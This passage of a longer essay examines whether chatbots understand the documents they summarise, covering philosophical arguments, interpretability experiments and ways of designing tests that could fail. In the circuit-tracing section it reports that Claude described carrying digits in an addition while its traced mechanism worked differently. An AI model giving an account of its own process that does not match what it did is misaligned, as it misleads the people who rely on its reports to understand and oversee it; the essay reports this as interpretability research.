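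Unlike Searle's room, the octopus eventually gives itself away by its behaviour. Today's chatbots can give sensible advice about bears, partly because their training text discusses bears and sticks at length, while the octopus had heard only two people chatting. Bender and Koller could reply that such advice comes from the people who wrote about bears. But their argument would then depend on their definition of meaning rather than on anything the system fails to do.

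The objection is also weaker for summaries than for language in general, since a summary relates one text to another. To work out that the Pellow ferry is probably closing, a reader has to connect the bridge, the passenger counts and the scrapyard, and having been on a ferry would help little with that. Lack of first-hand experience might matter more in summarising a patient's diary, where the reader has to judge which symptom was hardest to live with.

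### Meaning without intentions

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) make a different argument in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*. They claim that words have a meaning on a particular occasion only if the speaker has certain intentions, and that language models don't have those intentions.

In the main example, a speaker called Sita says that a bat is stuck in the window. She might mean the animal or the sports equipment. Suppose she means the animal, but everyone else can see a baseball bat there. Most people would say that her statement is false, so her intention helps determine what she said even when her listeners naturally take it the other way. The intention needn't be conscious, as long as her thought about the animal explains why she used the word.

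Several philosophers reject the first premise. Matthew Mandelkern and the linguist Tal Linzen point out that people can refer to things they know almost nothing about. Someone who reads on an unreliable website that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, and repeats it, has said something false about Peano, because Gödel proved it. The name refers to Peano because of its history in a community of speakers, and a model's training text has the same history. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever similarly argue that a system can refer to whatever is the main causal source of its information. Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer that borrowing a name requires an intention to use it as others do. Saul Kripke illustrated this with someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and decides to give it to a pet aardvark.

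Their case for the second premise is weaker. They argue that a model uses the same numerical code for "bat" whichever kind is meant, so nothing inside it could determine which is meant. That is true only of the code the model starts with. Beckmann and Queloz (2025) explain in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* that attention then adds information from the surrounding words. If "bank" appears near "water", "mud" and "fish", the model's later layers represent it as a riverbank. This removes one reason for thinking that a model couldn't intend anything, though it doesn't prove that it does.

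Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that people learn true things from chatbots. They say readers give the output an "ersatz meaning" by pretending a competent speaker wrote it, as they might with an ant's trail that happened to spell out a sentence. A reader can check this meaning against the source document, so even a strictly meaningless summary could be faithful and well chosen. Their argument also does not settle whether the process that produced the summary followed the document's content.

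### Does good prediction force understanding?

Hinton, by contrast, argues that a system can predict text really well only by understanding it, so training it to predict forces it to understand. He says people who dismiss chatbots as glorified autocomplete haven't thought about what really good autocomplete would require. Suppose the ferry passage continued, "By next summer, anyone who wants to cross here will have to use the", and stopped. Many words commonly follow "use the", but a system that had followed the story would predict "bridge".

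In *I disagree with Geoff Hinton regarding “glorified autocomplete”*, the statistician Andrew Gelman objects that he does a lot of autocomplete himself. When a colleague describes a problem in a research meeting, it reminds him of a related one, and he responds with a suggestion or a story. This is often useful, but he regards it as shallow. Occasionally he has to stop and reason carefully, which feels different and produces different results. He concludes that Hinton has overlooked how much people can do by association alone.

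Bob Carpenter, who works with Gelman, replied under the post that a system has to keep track of who did what to whom, or it couldn't use pronouns sensibly. He also mentioned Herbert Simon's theory that people learn by turning chains of reasoning into associations they can use directly. If that theory is right, Gelman's quick suggestions draw on years of careful thinking and are a good example of intuition as Simon defined it. A chatbot's associations, by contrast, come largely from text in which other people had done the thinking.

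The weak point in Hinton's argument is the phrase "really well". A model can predict many of the words in a text from grammar and familiar phrases alone, and few words require it to follow the whole story. Training reduces the average error over all words, so a model can improve a great deal before following the story matters much. As it improves, a larger share of its remaining errors will be ones that only comprehension, or a very good substitute, could correct. This is a reason to expect some comprehension in strong models, but it doesn't establish how much a particular model has or whether the model uses it when summarising.

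### Where the parties differ

In a 2025 paper, Anders Søgaard, who works on philosophy and language technology, sorted the debate about meaning into five standard positions. They differ on whether plain language models have meaning or only chatbots with further training do, and on whether that meaning is inferential (how words relate to one another), referential (how words relate to things in the world) or both. They also differ on whether reference depends on causes inside or outside the system. Søgaard counted 16 possible combinations and found defenders for only five. He prefers a sixth, in which both kinds of system have both kinds of meaning.

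The table uses the same distinctions to compare the arguments above. It also includes Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill, who argue that meaning comes from the relations between concepts.

| Who | What gives words their meaning | Does a model's output have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Bender and Koller | A link to what a speaker wants to communicate | Not if the model learned only from text |
| Hattiangadi and Schoubye | The speaker's intentions, within shared conventions | No |
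| Piantadosi and Hill | The role a concept plays among other concepts | Yes, for at least some words |
| Mandelkern and Linzen | A word's history in a community | They see no clear reason why not |
| Cappelen and Dever | The main causal source of the information | Yes, in some cases |

Much of the disagreement is about how words refer to things in the world, while choosing what to put in a summary depends more on how a document's statements relate to each other. Someone could therefore agree with Bender and Koller about meaning and still think that a model selects information by tracking a document's structure.

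Murray Shanahan, a computer scientist at Imperial College London, thinks the question is largely about how we use words. People learn "know", "believe" and "understand" by living among other people. Following the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, he looks at how they use these words instead of searching for a hidden essence. In *Talking About Large Language Models*, he says that when we ask a model who first walked on the Moon, we are really asking which words are likely to come next, given how words are distributed in human writing. He accepts "it knows" as convenient shorthand but warns against taking it literally. It is partly up to speakers how far to extend such words to an unfamiliar kind of system.

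This explains why the debate is so hard to settle, but some of its questions are about facts rather than wording. For example, whether a model's summary changes when the main point of a document changes doesn't depend on what we call the ability.

### Block's table of stored answers

In 1981, the philosopher Ned Block gave a reason to look inside a system. He imagined a machine that stores every sensible conversation up to a certain length. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds a stored conversation that starts the same way and prints the next line. It could pass for a person, yet Block held that all the intelligence it displays belongs to its programmers.

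A program that stored every possible document of up to a hundred words, each with an expert's summary, would summarise them perfectly without understanding any of them. If a system that does understand them could produce the same summaries, the two must differ in how they work.

The usual reply is that nobody could build such a machine. Even with only ten sensible choices for each word, there would be 10¹⁰⁰ possible hundred-word documents, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Any real system that summarises unfamiliar documents must therefore use a more general method. But TextRank and the copy-delete strategy are also general methods, so the reply rules out pure lookup without showing which of the remaining methods a chatbot uses.

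Beckmann and Queloz try to answer a broader version of that question. They argue that research on the inner workings of language models has made it increasingly hard to defend the view, held by some sceptics, that these models are rough approximations of Block's machine.

### Finding a feature and changing it

A network's activity at any one point is a long list of numbers. The individual numbers are hard to interpret, because each one helps to encode many things at once. A common way to separate them is to train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites the list x as a sum of a few features:

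x ≈ b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃ + …

where b is a fixed starting point, each d is the pattern of numbers that encodes one feature, and each z is how active that feature is. Most of the z values are zero for any given text. Researchers look at the texts that activate a feature most strongly and work out what it seems to represent.

This only establishes a correlation, and the interpretation can be wrong. Thomas Heap and colleagues found in 2025 that sparse autoencoders can produce interpretable-looking features even from networks with random connections, which have learned nothing. Researchers therefore change the feature and see whether the output changes as expected. To remove a set of features S, they subtract its contribution and let the model continue from the new list:

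x′ = x − Σᵢ zᵢdᵢ, for every feature i in S

*Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (2026) uses this kind of subtraction to test the effects of selected features. Researchers can increase a feature's activity instead of removing it.

Another method, activation patching, doesn't require anyone to identify features first. *A Circuit for Plural Reference* (2026) describes it as swapping part of a model's internal activity for activity from a different input and measuring how much the prediction changes. *Beyond Scores* (2026) applies it to models that rate summaries from 1 to 5, and calculates the effect of each swap as

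effect = (X_patched − X_corrupt) / (X_clean − X_corrupt)

where X is a measure of the model's rating. Suppose a model gives a good summary 4.2 and a damaged version 2.2. The researchers run it on the damaged version but copy in the activity of one component from the good version, and the rating rises to 3.2. The effect is (3.2 − 2.2) / (4.2 − 2.2), or 0.5, so restoring that component recovers half the difference. *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026) warns that such results can vary a lot with the choice of method and measure.

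### Concepts, situations and principles

Beckmann and Queloz define understanding as grasping connections, and divide it into three tiers.

**Conceptual understanding** connects different descriptions of the same thing. Their example is a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, which Adly Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic found in Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024. It became active for text that named the bridge or described it indirectly, in several languages, and for photographs of it. Only that bridge produced its highest activity. The feature evidently also affects what the model writes, because when the researchers fixed it at ten times its normal maximum and asked Claude about its physical form, Claude replied, "I am the Golden Gate Bridge."

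**State-of-the-world understanding** connects concepts into facts and tracks changes. The main experiment used Othello, a board game in which a single move can flip many discs from one colour to the other. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model on lists of moves, without giving it the rules or showing it a board. The model learned to produce legal moves almost every time, even in games whose opening they had left out of its training.

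The team then trained probes, small programs that try to read a particular fact from a network's activity. The best ones identified the state of each square with an error rate of 1.7 per cent. When the team changed the model's internal record of a disc from black to white, the model's moves became legal for the altered board. In a follow-up, Neel Nanda and colleagues found that the record was simpler than it had seemed, because the model labelled discs as "mine" or "yours" rather than black or white.

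Following a story similarly requires a reader to keep track of where people are and what they know. But Othello has only 64 squares with three possible states each, and stories are much less tidy. The model also seemed to rely less on its internal representation of the board near the end of a game, when simpler rules of thumb may have been enough.

**Principled understanding** replaces many separate facts with one rule. Nanda and colleagues trained a small network on addition that wraps round at 113, as hours do at 12, so 55 + 71 gives 13 instead of 126. At first the network memorised the training examples and failed on new ones. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it began to get nearly all the new ones right.

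When the researchers took the network apart, they found that it represented each number as an angle on a circle and combined the angles with a formula from school trigonometry:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb), with w = 2πk/113

where k is a whole number that sets how quickly the angle goes round. The network scores every possible answer c by cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct. With k = 1, the neighbouring answers score 0.998, which makes the right one hard to pick out. At a faster setting such as k = 40 they score −0.61, but some wrong answers further away score almost 1. The network combines five settings, and only the correct answer does well on all of them.

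The researchers confirmed this by disabling the parts of the network that carried out the method, and then disabling everything else. The network had moved from something like Block's table to a rule that also covers new cases, like the formula for falling objects in Chen and colleagues' example.

The three experiments show that training a model on prediction can produce the kinds of internal structure that comprehension would need, so a model's training method alone doesn't prove that it lacks such structure. None of the experiments involved a summary.

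### Many mechanisms at once

The small network in the addition experiment ended up with one main method, but large models usually run several in parallel for the same task. Beckmann and Queloz call this a "motley mix" and compare a model's output to the verdict of a huge committee whose members vary greatly in expertise and mostly work alone.

Some of the best evidence comes from two papers that Anthropic published in 2025, *Circuit Tracing* and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. The researchers built a substitute for part of the network out of interpretable features, then traced which features activated which others as the model answered a particular prompt. To check the results, they suppressed or added features in the original model.

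When Claude 3.5 Haiku calculated 36 + 59, one pathway estimated that the total was about 92 while another worked out that it must end in 5. Together they gave 95. Asked how it had got the answer, Claude described adding the ones and carrying the 1, as children learn at school. This explanation was plausible and probably came from human descriptions of addition, but it didn't match the process the researchers had traced. Nisbett and Wilson found something similar in people.

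In another experiment, Claude completed a rhyming couplet. The first line ended in "grab it", and Claude ended the second with "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" were already active before Claude began that line. When the researchers suppressed them, Claude ended the line with "habit" instead. It had planned the final word well ahead and built the line towards it. A chatbot might similarly settle on a document's main point before it starts to summarise, although nobody has shown this.

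The researchers said the method gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published are among the successes.

A model can also contain a good mechanism and still give a bad answer. Beckmann and Queloz describe studies of syllogisms in which a circuit that processed the logical form correctly was outweighed by others that responded to the content. The models were less likely to accept a valid argument when its premises were implausible. Similarly, a model could process a document's argument correctly and still report a more plausible finding in place of the actual one.

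Researchers may be able to separate what a model remembers from what it reads. Jack Merullo and colleagues (2025) removed the parts of a model that mattered for only a few inputs. The model became worse at reciting training text and at answering questions from memory, but it mostly kept its ability to reason logically and to answer questions about a text in front of it. If the technique works for longer tasks, researchers could use it to find out how much of a summary of a famous novel comes from memory and how much from reading the text provided.

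A single verdict on whether a chatbot understands what it summarises is misleading, because the same chatbot may rely on the position of sentences in a news report and summarise *Hamlet* from memory, but work out the main point of an unfamiliar letter.

### Who did what to whom

A summary can mention all the right people and still mix up who did what. To avoid this, a model has to store the arrangement of the words as well as the words themselves. Adding up the codes for "cats", "chase" and "dogs" isn't enough, because "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" would give the same total.

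McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, tested whether models solve this problem by pairing each word with a role, such as subject or object. Their formula for the code of a whole sentence is

W(Σᵢ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b

where f is the code for a word, r is the code for its role, and ⊗ combines the two so that the same word in a different role gives a different result. W and b convert the total into the form the network uses. In the simplest version, with A = 1, B = 2 and C = 3, the pair CA becomes (3, 1) and AC becomes (1, 3), so the order survives.

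The team first looked at how seven open language models encoded the full stop at the end of a sentence. They trained a separate decoder to reconstruct the sentence from that code alone. It reconstructed simple sentences such as "The spy helped the poet" perfectly, and usually got more than half of the complicated ones word for word. When the team replaced the models' codes with ones calculated from the formula, the decoder did about as well, and often did better on complicated sentences. The most successful roles were based on word order, not grammar.

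This showed that the information was there, but not that the models used it. To test that, the team replaced the internal codes for the input in one of the models, GPT-OSS-20b, with the formula's approximations while it worked on arithmetic, logic, computer code and sentence grammar. Its behaviour stayed largely the same. The researchers also edited the codes for "the clever doctor helped the lawyer" to move "clever" from the subject to the object, and a model then behaved as if it had read "the doctor helped the clever lawyer".

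The result counts against the idea that models process a sentence as a loose collection of words. It also suggests that a model may gather a sentence's content at the full stop, where it would be easy to retrieve when writing a summary. But the test sentences were short and artificial, and the tasks did not require a model to identify which sentence mattered.

Newsroom America's headline, *Yale-Led Study Offers Clues on How AI Chatbots 'Reason' Like Humans* (2026), goes further than the paper. McCoy and colleagues describe how models store information, but explicitly leave open how the models produce the codes. A person and a machine could both keep track of who helped whom and still reason quite differently.

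### Has anyone traced summarising?

No published study appears to have identified what represents importance inside a current chatbot, changed it, and shown that the summary changes as a result. The closest attempt, *Mechanistic Interpretability of GPT-like Models on Summarization Tasks* (Mishra, 2025), compared a small version of GPT-2 before and after training it to summarise news articles.

After training, 62 per cent of the model's attention heads, the units that compare words, concentrated on fewer words than before. One head had learned to focus on the first sentences of paragraphs. Attention changed most in layers 2, 3 and 5, which Mishra calls a "summarization circuit". To test the idea, he applied an efficient training method to those layers only. The resulting model scored 0.182 on ROUGE-1, compared with 0.148 when he applied the method more broadly.

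The higher score doesn't show that these layers choose the content. Mishra also used different training settings for the targeted version, which could explain some of the gain. He acknowledges that he did no causal tracing and didn't systematically disable combinations of neurons. The paper is also inconsistent about which layers changed most, and elsewhere identifies them as layers 5 to 8.

More fundamentally, the model could hardly summarise. Even with full training, its ROUGE-1 score was 0.186. In See and colleagues' study of the same news collection, an article's first three sentences scored more than twice as high, so copying them would probably have worked much better. The head that focuses on the start of each paragraph may be a real shortcut inside a network, but it is weak evidence about Claude or GPT.

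Other studies cover parts of the problem. The attention measurements on novels show where a small model's attention went, but they involved no intervention on the model. *Beyond Scores* intervenes on models that judge summaries, and judging may use different mechanisms from writing. Beckmann and Queloz also mention work by Julian Minder and colleagues (2025), who found features that respond to requests for a summary. This bears on the claim in *Language Models and Meaning* that someone who had learned a language purely by prediction wouldn't know when somebody was asking for a summary. A model can at least detect the request, though detecting it is much easier than fulfilling it.

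Suppose researchers found a feature that was active for the important sentences in a document. In the Pellow ferry passage, they could reduce the feature's activity at the sentence about the bridge and increase it at the one about tea. If the summary then dropped the bridge and mentioned the tea, the feature would be part of how the model selects information. This would be better evidence than asking the model for its reasons, since Claude's explanation of how it did addition didn't match what researchers found inside it.

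It would still not show what the feature responds to. If researchers changed a feature that tracked position or repeated vocabulary, the effect on the summary would be the same. To support a claim of comprehension, the feature would have to track the content even when the wording and order changed. For instance, it should become less active at the sentence about the bridge if another part of the passage were edited to say that the bridge had never opened to traffic.

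Even that would not make the selection human-like, because a model could respond to a document's content and still give weight to different things than people do, as happened with the clinical trials in Trienes and colleagues' study. Tracing how a model makes its choices can't show whether it makes them as people do without a comparison with people.

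## How to design a test that could fail

Nearly every explanation of how chatbots summarise predicts that they will summarise an ordinary news report well. A test can distinguish between the explanations only if they predict different results, so that at least one could turn out to be wrong. Some well-known tests of language models did not meet this condition, and researchers learned a lot from finding out why.

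### A word that gave the answer away

The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task is supposed to show whether a computer can follow an argument. Each item has a claim, a reason for it and two further statements. One statement, called the warrant, makes the reason support the claim. The other makes the same reason support the opposite claim. Niven and Kao (2019), in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, give an example that runs roughly as follows:

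- Claim: Google isn't a monopoly that does harm.
- Reason: Nobody is forced to use it.
- Warrant: Rival search engines don't send their users on to Google.
- Alternative: Every rival search engine sends its users on to Google.

Picking the warrant seems to require knowing what a monopoly is and that Google is a search engine. Yet BERT, an early language model, picked the right statement 77 per cent of the time in its best run, while people without training averaged 80 per cent.

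Niven and Kao doubted that BERT had the necessary knowledge, so they looked for words that gave the answer away. In 64 per cent of the items, "not" helped to tell the two statements apart, and the one containing it was correct 61 per cent of the time. Following that rule and guessing on the remaining items would give

0.64 × 0.61 + 0.36 × 0.50 = 0.57

or 57 per cent. This is well short of 77, but "not" was only the strongest of many such cues. Common words such as "is", "do" and "are" also carried a little information.

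Two experiments showed how much the cues mattered. In the first, Niven and Kao removed the claim and the reason, which left BERT with only the two statements to choose between. It still scored as high as 71 per cent. In the second, they added a copy of every test item with the claim reversed ("Google is a harmful monopoly"), which made the other statement the right answer. Any word that pointed to the right answer in the original therefore pointed to the wrong one in the copy. BERT's best score fell to 53 per cent and its average to 50 per cent, which is what guessing would give.

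*The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task* (2017) came close to finding this. It added mirrored items to the training data but not to the test, and its models did no better than chance. It took this as a sign that a system could not solve the task by looking at words or phrases. In hindsight, a likelier explanation is that the mirrored items stopped the models from learning the cues that would have worked on the test.

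BERT was far weaker than current chatbots, and it had trained on 1,210 examples of this task, which gave it ample opportunity to learn the dataset's quirks. Its failure is therefore no evidence about chatbots in 2026, but both experiments can be adapted to test summaries. An experimenter can delete the sentence on which a document's main point depends and ask for a summary. If the summary still states the main point, that point was too easy to guess from the rest of the document. The counterpart of the mirrored items is an edit that changes a document's main point but keeps its surface cues.

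Mitchell and Krakauer suggest that for very large models, any test may contain statistical patterns that allow near-perfect scores without humanlike understanding, and that people may be unable to see those patterns. This is a fair warning about relying on a single test, but a sceptic who applied it without limit could explain away any result. A sceptic's objection is stronger when it names a particular cue, because researchers can then remove the cue and see whether the score falls.

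Mitchell and Krakauer also ask whether a pattern that works well enough should still be called a shortcut. For summaries, a reasonable answer is that a shortcut fails when the content changes but the cue stays the same. If a model's method still finds the main point after edits and rewording, and in unfamiliar kinds of document, calling it a shortcut seems to add little.

### When a test measures something else in a model

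Even a test without word cues can measure a different ability from the one it is named for, which is the problem of construct validity. In people, for example, the Cognitive Reflection Test measures the habit of checking a tempting first answer. A model that has learned how to solve such puzzles could pass without having a tempting first answer to check.

Psychologists face the same problem when they give a questionnaire designed for one group, such as adults, to another, such as children. They check whether the questions work the same way in both groups, a property called measurement invariance. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023) points out that many researchers gave personality tests to language models and assumed that the property held.

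Someone who agrees with "I enjoy parties" will usually disagree with "I avoid parties", so adding up such answers gives a meaningful score for sociability. If a model agrees with both statements, the total still looks like a score, but it doesn't measure sociability. In *Cognitive phantoms in LLMs through the lens of latent variables*, Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg (2024) studied whether the answers of people and models have the same underlying structure. They concluded that questionnaires designed for people do not validly measure similar traits in models, and that the traits may not exist in models. Also in 2024, Lea Löhn and colleagues reviewed 25 studies that had given psychological tests to models, and found a general lack of suitable methods for checking whether the tests were reliable and valid.

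Before treating a chatbot's good summaries as a sign of comprehension, researchers would have to check whether summary quality correlates with performance on other tasks using the same documents, such as answering new questions and noticing contradictions. If a model answers new questions much better about the documents it summarised well than about the ones it summarised badly, the quality of its summaries is evidence about its comprehension. If there is no such connection, the summaries may be excellent, but a test based on them measures only summarising.

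### Fairness in both directions

The philosophers Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf describe two ways of judging models unfairly. One is to conclude that a model lacks an ability when something incidental prevented the model from showing it. The other is to dismiss a model's success because the model achieved it differently from a person.

Ai and colleagues' study of important clauses may be an example of the first mistake. GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 5 did badly until they saw one example of what the researchers meant by "important". The people who wrote the original summaries had learned this from guidelines. The second mistake is common in arguments about what models are. In *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, Hussain, Mata and Wulff object when people call models "just" next-token predictors without saying which critical capacities the models lack,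 or showing that they lack them.

Researchers can also be too generous to the models. In Shultz and colleagues' comparison, for example, only GPT-4 could consult the stories while answering. A defender of the models can also blame each failure on an awkward prompt or a short output limit. Like a sceptic's suspicions about cues, these excuses should be tested, in this case by removing the supposed obstacle and seeing whether the score rises.

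Capraro (2026), in *LLMorphism*, warns that because chatbots write like people, people may start to believe that their own minds work like chatbots. Capraro argues that similar language does not imply a similar cognitive architecture. The same argument applies to the claim that a chatbot must read as people do because its summaries resemble theirs.

People and models sometimes need different versions of a test for the comparison to be fair. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had people and language models play rock-paper-scissors against a computer. Language models have biases in the ordinary version of the game, so the researchers replaced the models' three choices with the letters J, Q and Z. This was sensible, but the difference between the two versions might have affected the results. Having some of the people play the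 letter version would have shown whether it did.

The same study shows how to compare methods as well as scores. In a second game, the player is an employee who decides in each of 150 rounds whether to work or shirk, while an employer decides whether to inspect. The employer is a computer program that adapts to the employee. GPT-5's average earnings did not differ significantly from those of the 67 people who played. But players can earn the same amount with different strategies, so the team fitted several formulas to the sequence of choices:

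- One learns only which choice has paid off in the past.
- Another predicts the employer's next move from its earlier ones.
- A third also takes into account how the player's own choices will influence the employer.

The third formula fitted people's choices best. The team fitted the same formulas to the models and found that strategies varied markedly with a model's developer and size.

Researchers could fit a formula to predict whether a writer keeps a statement in a summary, based on the statement's position, its length, the vocabulary it shares with the rest of the document and the number of later events that depend on it. They would fit the formula separately to a model's summaries and to people's. If position got most of the weight for the model, but later events got most of it for people, their methods would differ even if their summaries were usually alike. Researchers can compare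 only the formulas that someone has thought of, so a good fit would make a shared method more plausible but wouldn't prove it.

### Success on every attempt

A single summary may be good or bad by luck. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of luck in *Humanity's First Exam*. They wrote 544 questions that most people find easy, grouped into 136 families of four close variants. One question asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them.

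The five best of 18 models answered 96 to 98 per cent of the questions correctly on a single try. When a family of four variants counted only if the model got all four right on every try, the same five averaged 85.8 per cent, ranging from 80.5 to 92.4.

The drop is smaller than it would be if mistakes fell at random. With four tries at each of four variants, a model needs sixteen correct answers to pass a family. If it got 97 per cent of answers right and its mistakes fell at random, it would pass only about 61 per cent of families (0.97¹⁶ ≈ 0.61). The actual figure is much higher, so the mistakes must cluster in particular families. These models are dependable on most easy tasks but repeatedly make mistakes on a few. An average over single tries hides this pattern.

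The benchmark exaggerates how often models fail at easy questions in general, because each family started from a question that at least one of five models had got wrong at least once in four tries. It also provides little evidence about reading, since visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, reports that 316 of the 544 questions include an image and that Google DeepMind keeps 432 of the 544 private, which makes it harder for models to learn the answers in training.

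The equivalent test for summaries would be to reword a document, change its names and ask for several summaries of each version. The model would pass only if every summary stated the right main point. The test must require correctness as well as consistency, because a program that always copies the first sentence is consistent. People should take the same test, because they also have lapses and nobody knows how often a good human summariser would pass.

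### A passing grade and almost no ridiculous answers

Leyton-Brown and Shoham (2024), in *Understanding Understanding*, build reliability into the definition of understanding. They start from the observation that people never just understand, but always understand something, such as arithmetic or magnetism. They describe a subject as a set of questions, each with some probability of coming up, and give every answer a score from 0 to 1. An answer that scores 0 is "ridiculous". A person or machine understands the subject if both of these conditions hold:

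average score ≥ PG

probability of a ridiculous answer ≤ RID

where PG is the passing grade, for example 0.7, and RID is the highest acceptable rate of ridiculous answers, for example 0.001.

An ordinary mistake only lowers the average score. The second condition captures occasional glaring mistakes, which averages miss. A tutor who usually explains history well but occasionally places Napoleon in the Second World War would leave a student wondering how much the tutor understood. An answer of "I don't know" may score well on a question that nobody can answer, but badly on the value of 1 + 1.

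If summaries were scored this way, a summary would lose some marks for leaving out a secondary finding, but would score 0 for reporting that a drug doubled the risk of stroke when the trial found that it halved the risk.

Nobody can ask every possible question, so a tester has to take a random sample and work out how much confidence it justifies. Suppose the true rate of ridiculous answers is p. The probability of seeing none in n independent questions is (1 − p)ⁿ. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, the tester needs a sample so large that a system with a rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 would get through it without a failure at most 5 per cent of the time:

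0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,994.2

To show with 95 per cent confidence that a chatbot gives ridiculous answers less than once in 1,000 questions, a test needs 2,995 questions without a single ridiculous answer. If there is one, the required number rises to about 4,740. A perfect record on 100 questions only rules out rates above about 3 per cent.

Leyton-Brown and Shoham suggest as a rule of thumb that 1,000 questions are often enough to estimate the average score, while 10,000 are often appropriate for estimating the rate of ridiculous answers. They estimate that each human judgement of an answer costs between $5 and $50. At $10 each, judging answers to the 2,995 questions would cost about $30,000, and the tester would have to pay again for each new version of the model.

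The calculation also requires the questions to be independent. A model that misreads one document may get dozens of questions about it wrong, so a test of summaries needs about 3,000 different documents rather than a hundred questions about each of thirty.

Explanations can reduce the number of cases a tester has to check. If a system gives the procedure it uses for multiplication, the tester can check the procedure once and give credit for every multiplication it covers. But the tester has to assume that the system used the procedure and will use it every time. Claude's mistaken account of how it added two numbers shows that the first assumption can be wrong. There is also no agreed procedure for finding the main point of a document, so explanations probably can't reduce the number of summaries a tester has to check.

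Under this framework, how a system works inside doesn't matter. Block's table of stored answers would count as understanding a subject if it covered enough of the questions. Leyton-Brown and Shoham accept this because they hold that two concepts with the same practical consequences are the same concept. Someone who disagrees can still use their two conditions as a demanding test of reliability.

A fair test would first measure how often competent people give ridiculous answers. If skilled summarisers reverse a finding once in 500 documents, a model's reversing one once in 800 is little reason to deny that it understands. In 2024 Leyton-Brown and Shoham judged that language models understood only the simplest subjects. Newer models have made that verdict out of date, but testers can apply the same procedure to them.

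### What each explanation predicts

A useful test would distinguish between four explanations for a chatbot's good summaries. The chatbot may rely on shortcuts. It may follow a document's content, but differently from people. It may understand the document much as people do, and so find the same documents hard. Or it may have something like an experienced reader's intuition, which recognises the main point without working it out. The table shows what each explanation predicts under five conditions.

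| Condition | Shortcuts | Comprehension unlike ours | Human-like comprehension | Human-like intuition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New texts | Good only where the text follows familiar conventions | Good | Good, but weaker where people also struggle | Good on familiar kinds of text, weaker on unfamiliar kinds |
| An edit that changes the main point | Summary stays much the same | Summary changes | Summary changes, except where people also miss the edit | Summary changes, unless the old point fits a more familiar pattern |
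| Sentences in shuffled order | Different choices if the cue is position, the same choices if it is vocabulary | No clear prediction | Somewhat worse, as with people | Much worse |
| No step-by-step reasoning | Little change | No clear prediction | Worse on difficult texts | Little change |
| Matching errors | Errors where the cues mislead, whether or not people make them | Errors on different texts from people | Errors on the same texts as people, and of the same kind | Errors like those of skilled people reading quickly |

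The edit that changes the main point best distinguishes shortcuts from the other three. Because a model and a person could succeed in quite different ways, comparing their errors is the best way to tell human-like reading from other kinds of comprehension.

Taking away step-by-step reasoning is a poor test on its own. A model with good intuition should do nearly as well without it, but so should a program that copies the first sentence. The result is evidence of intuition only if the model also responds correctly to the edits.

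Predictions about shuffled sentences are the least certain. William Chase and Herbert Simon found in 1973 that a chess master's superior memory for positions almost disappeared when the pieces were placed at random, presumably because there were no familiar patterns to recognise. Shuffling a story may disrupt a skilled reader's intuition in a similar way. But a patient reader can put the sentences back in order, and so can a model with enough room to write.

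"Comprehension unlike ours" makes the fewest predictions, which gives it an unfair advantage because almost any result would fit it except a failure to respond to edits. To make it easier to refute, its supporters would have to say how the model's reading differs from ours and what mistakes that difference should cause.

The research on the inner workings of models suggests that a chatbot may also use different methods for different documents, so an experimenter should report results for each kind of document separately.

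### An illustration: the same texts and the same limits

The following design is an illustration, and all its results are invented. It borrows length limits and unusual texts from *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models*, but also has people write summaries, to compare what people and chatbots do.

Writers produce 60 texts of about 600 words each, including letters, meeting notes, reports and stories, and never publish them. Each text has three versions. The first is the original, the second has a small edit that changes the main point, and the third has an equally small edit that does not.

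Suppose one text is a report that lists twelve faults in an accounting program. A sentence in the middle says the testers used a version the company *withdrew* in May. The main point is then that the report reveals little about the program customers use now. If the company *released* that version in May, the main point is that the current program has serious faults. This one-word change alters the significance of all twelve faults, though a summary might not mention the sentence that contains it. TextRank or a program that copies the opening would choose almost the same sentences in both versions. The harmless edit changes "May" to "June".

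Replacing "approved" with "rejected" in the sentence that announces a decision would make a weaker test, because a program that copied the sentence would appear to have understood the change.

The participants are 180 people who summarise documents as part of their work. Each of them summarises 12 texts, never seeing two versions of the same one, and every version gets 12 human summaries. Half the people have four minutes to read and summarise each text, and the others have no time limit. The people and the models get the same instructions and worked example, and both can look at the text while they write. Each summary is limited to either 20 or 50 words. Each model does the task with and without step-by-step reasoning, several times each way.

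Trienes and colleagues checked that their models roughly kept to the length limits and that longer summaries added to the shorter ones. This test needs the same checks, since a model that writes 30 words when the limit is 20 has an easier task than a person who keeps to the limit.

Before any summaries are written, two editors divide each text into about twenty statements and write down its main point. Scorers who don't know who wrote a summary then mark which of the statements it contains and whether it gives the main point, with no credit for style. TextRank and a program that copies the opening also summarise each text. The models summarise a second copy with the crucial sentence removed, to show whether they can guess the main point without it.

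The first result is how often the summary's main point changes when it should. Suppose it changes correctly in 80 per cent of texts for a model, 85 per cent for people and 3 per cent for TextRank, and the harmless edit hardly ever changes it for any of the three. With 60 texts, the model's figure has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so it is clearly different from TextRank's but not from people's.

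A test of 60 texts provides little evidence about how often a chatbot gives ridiculous answers, because even finding none would only rule out rates above about 5 per cent.

### Allowing for readers who disagree

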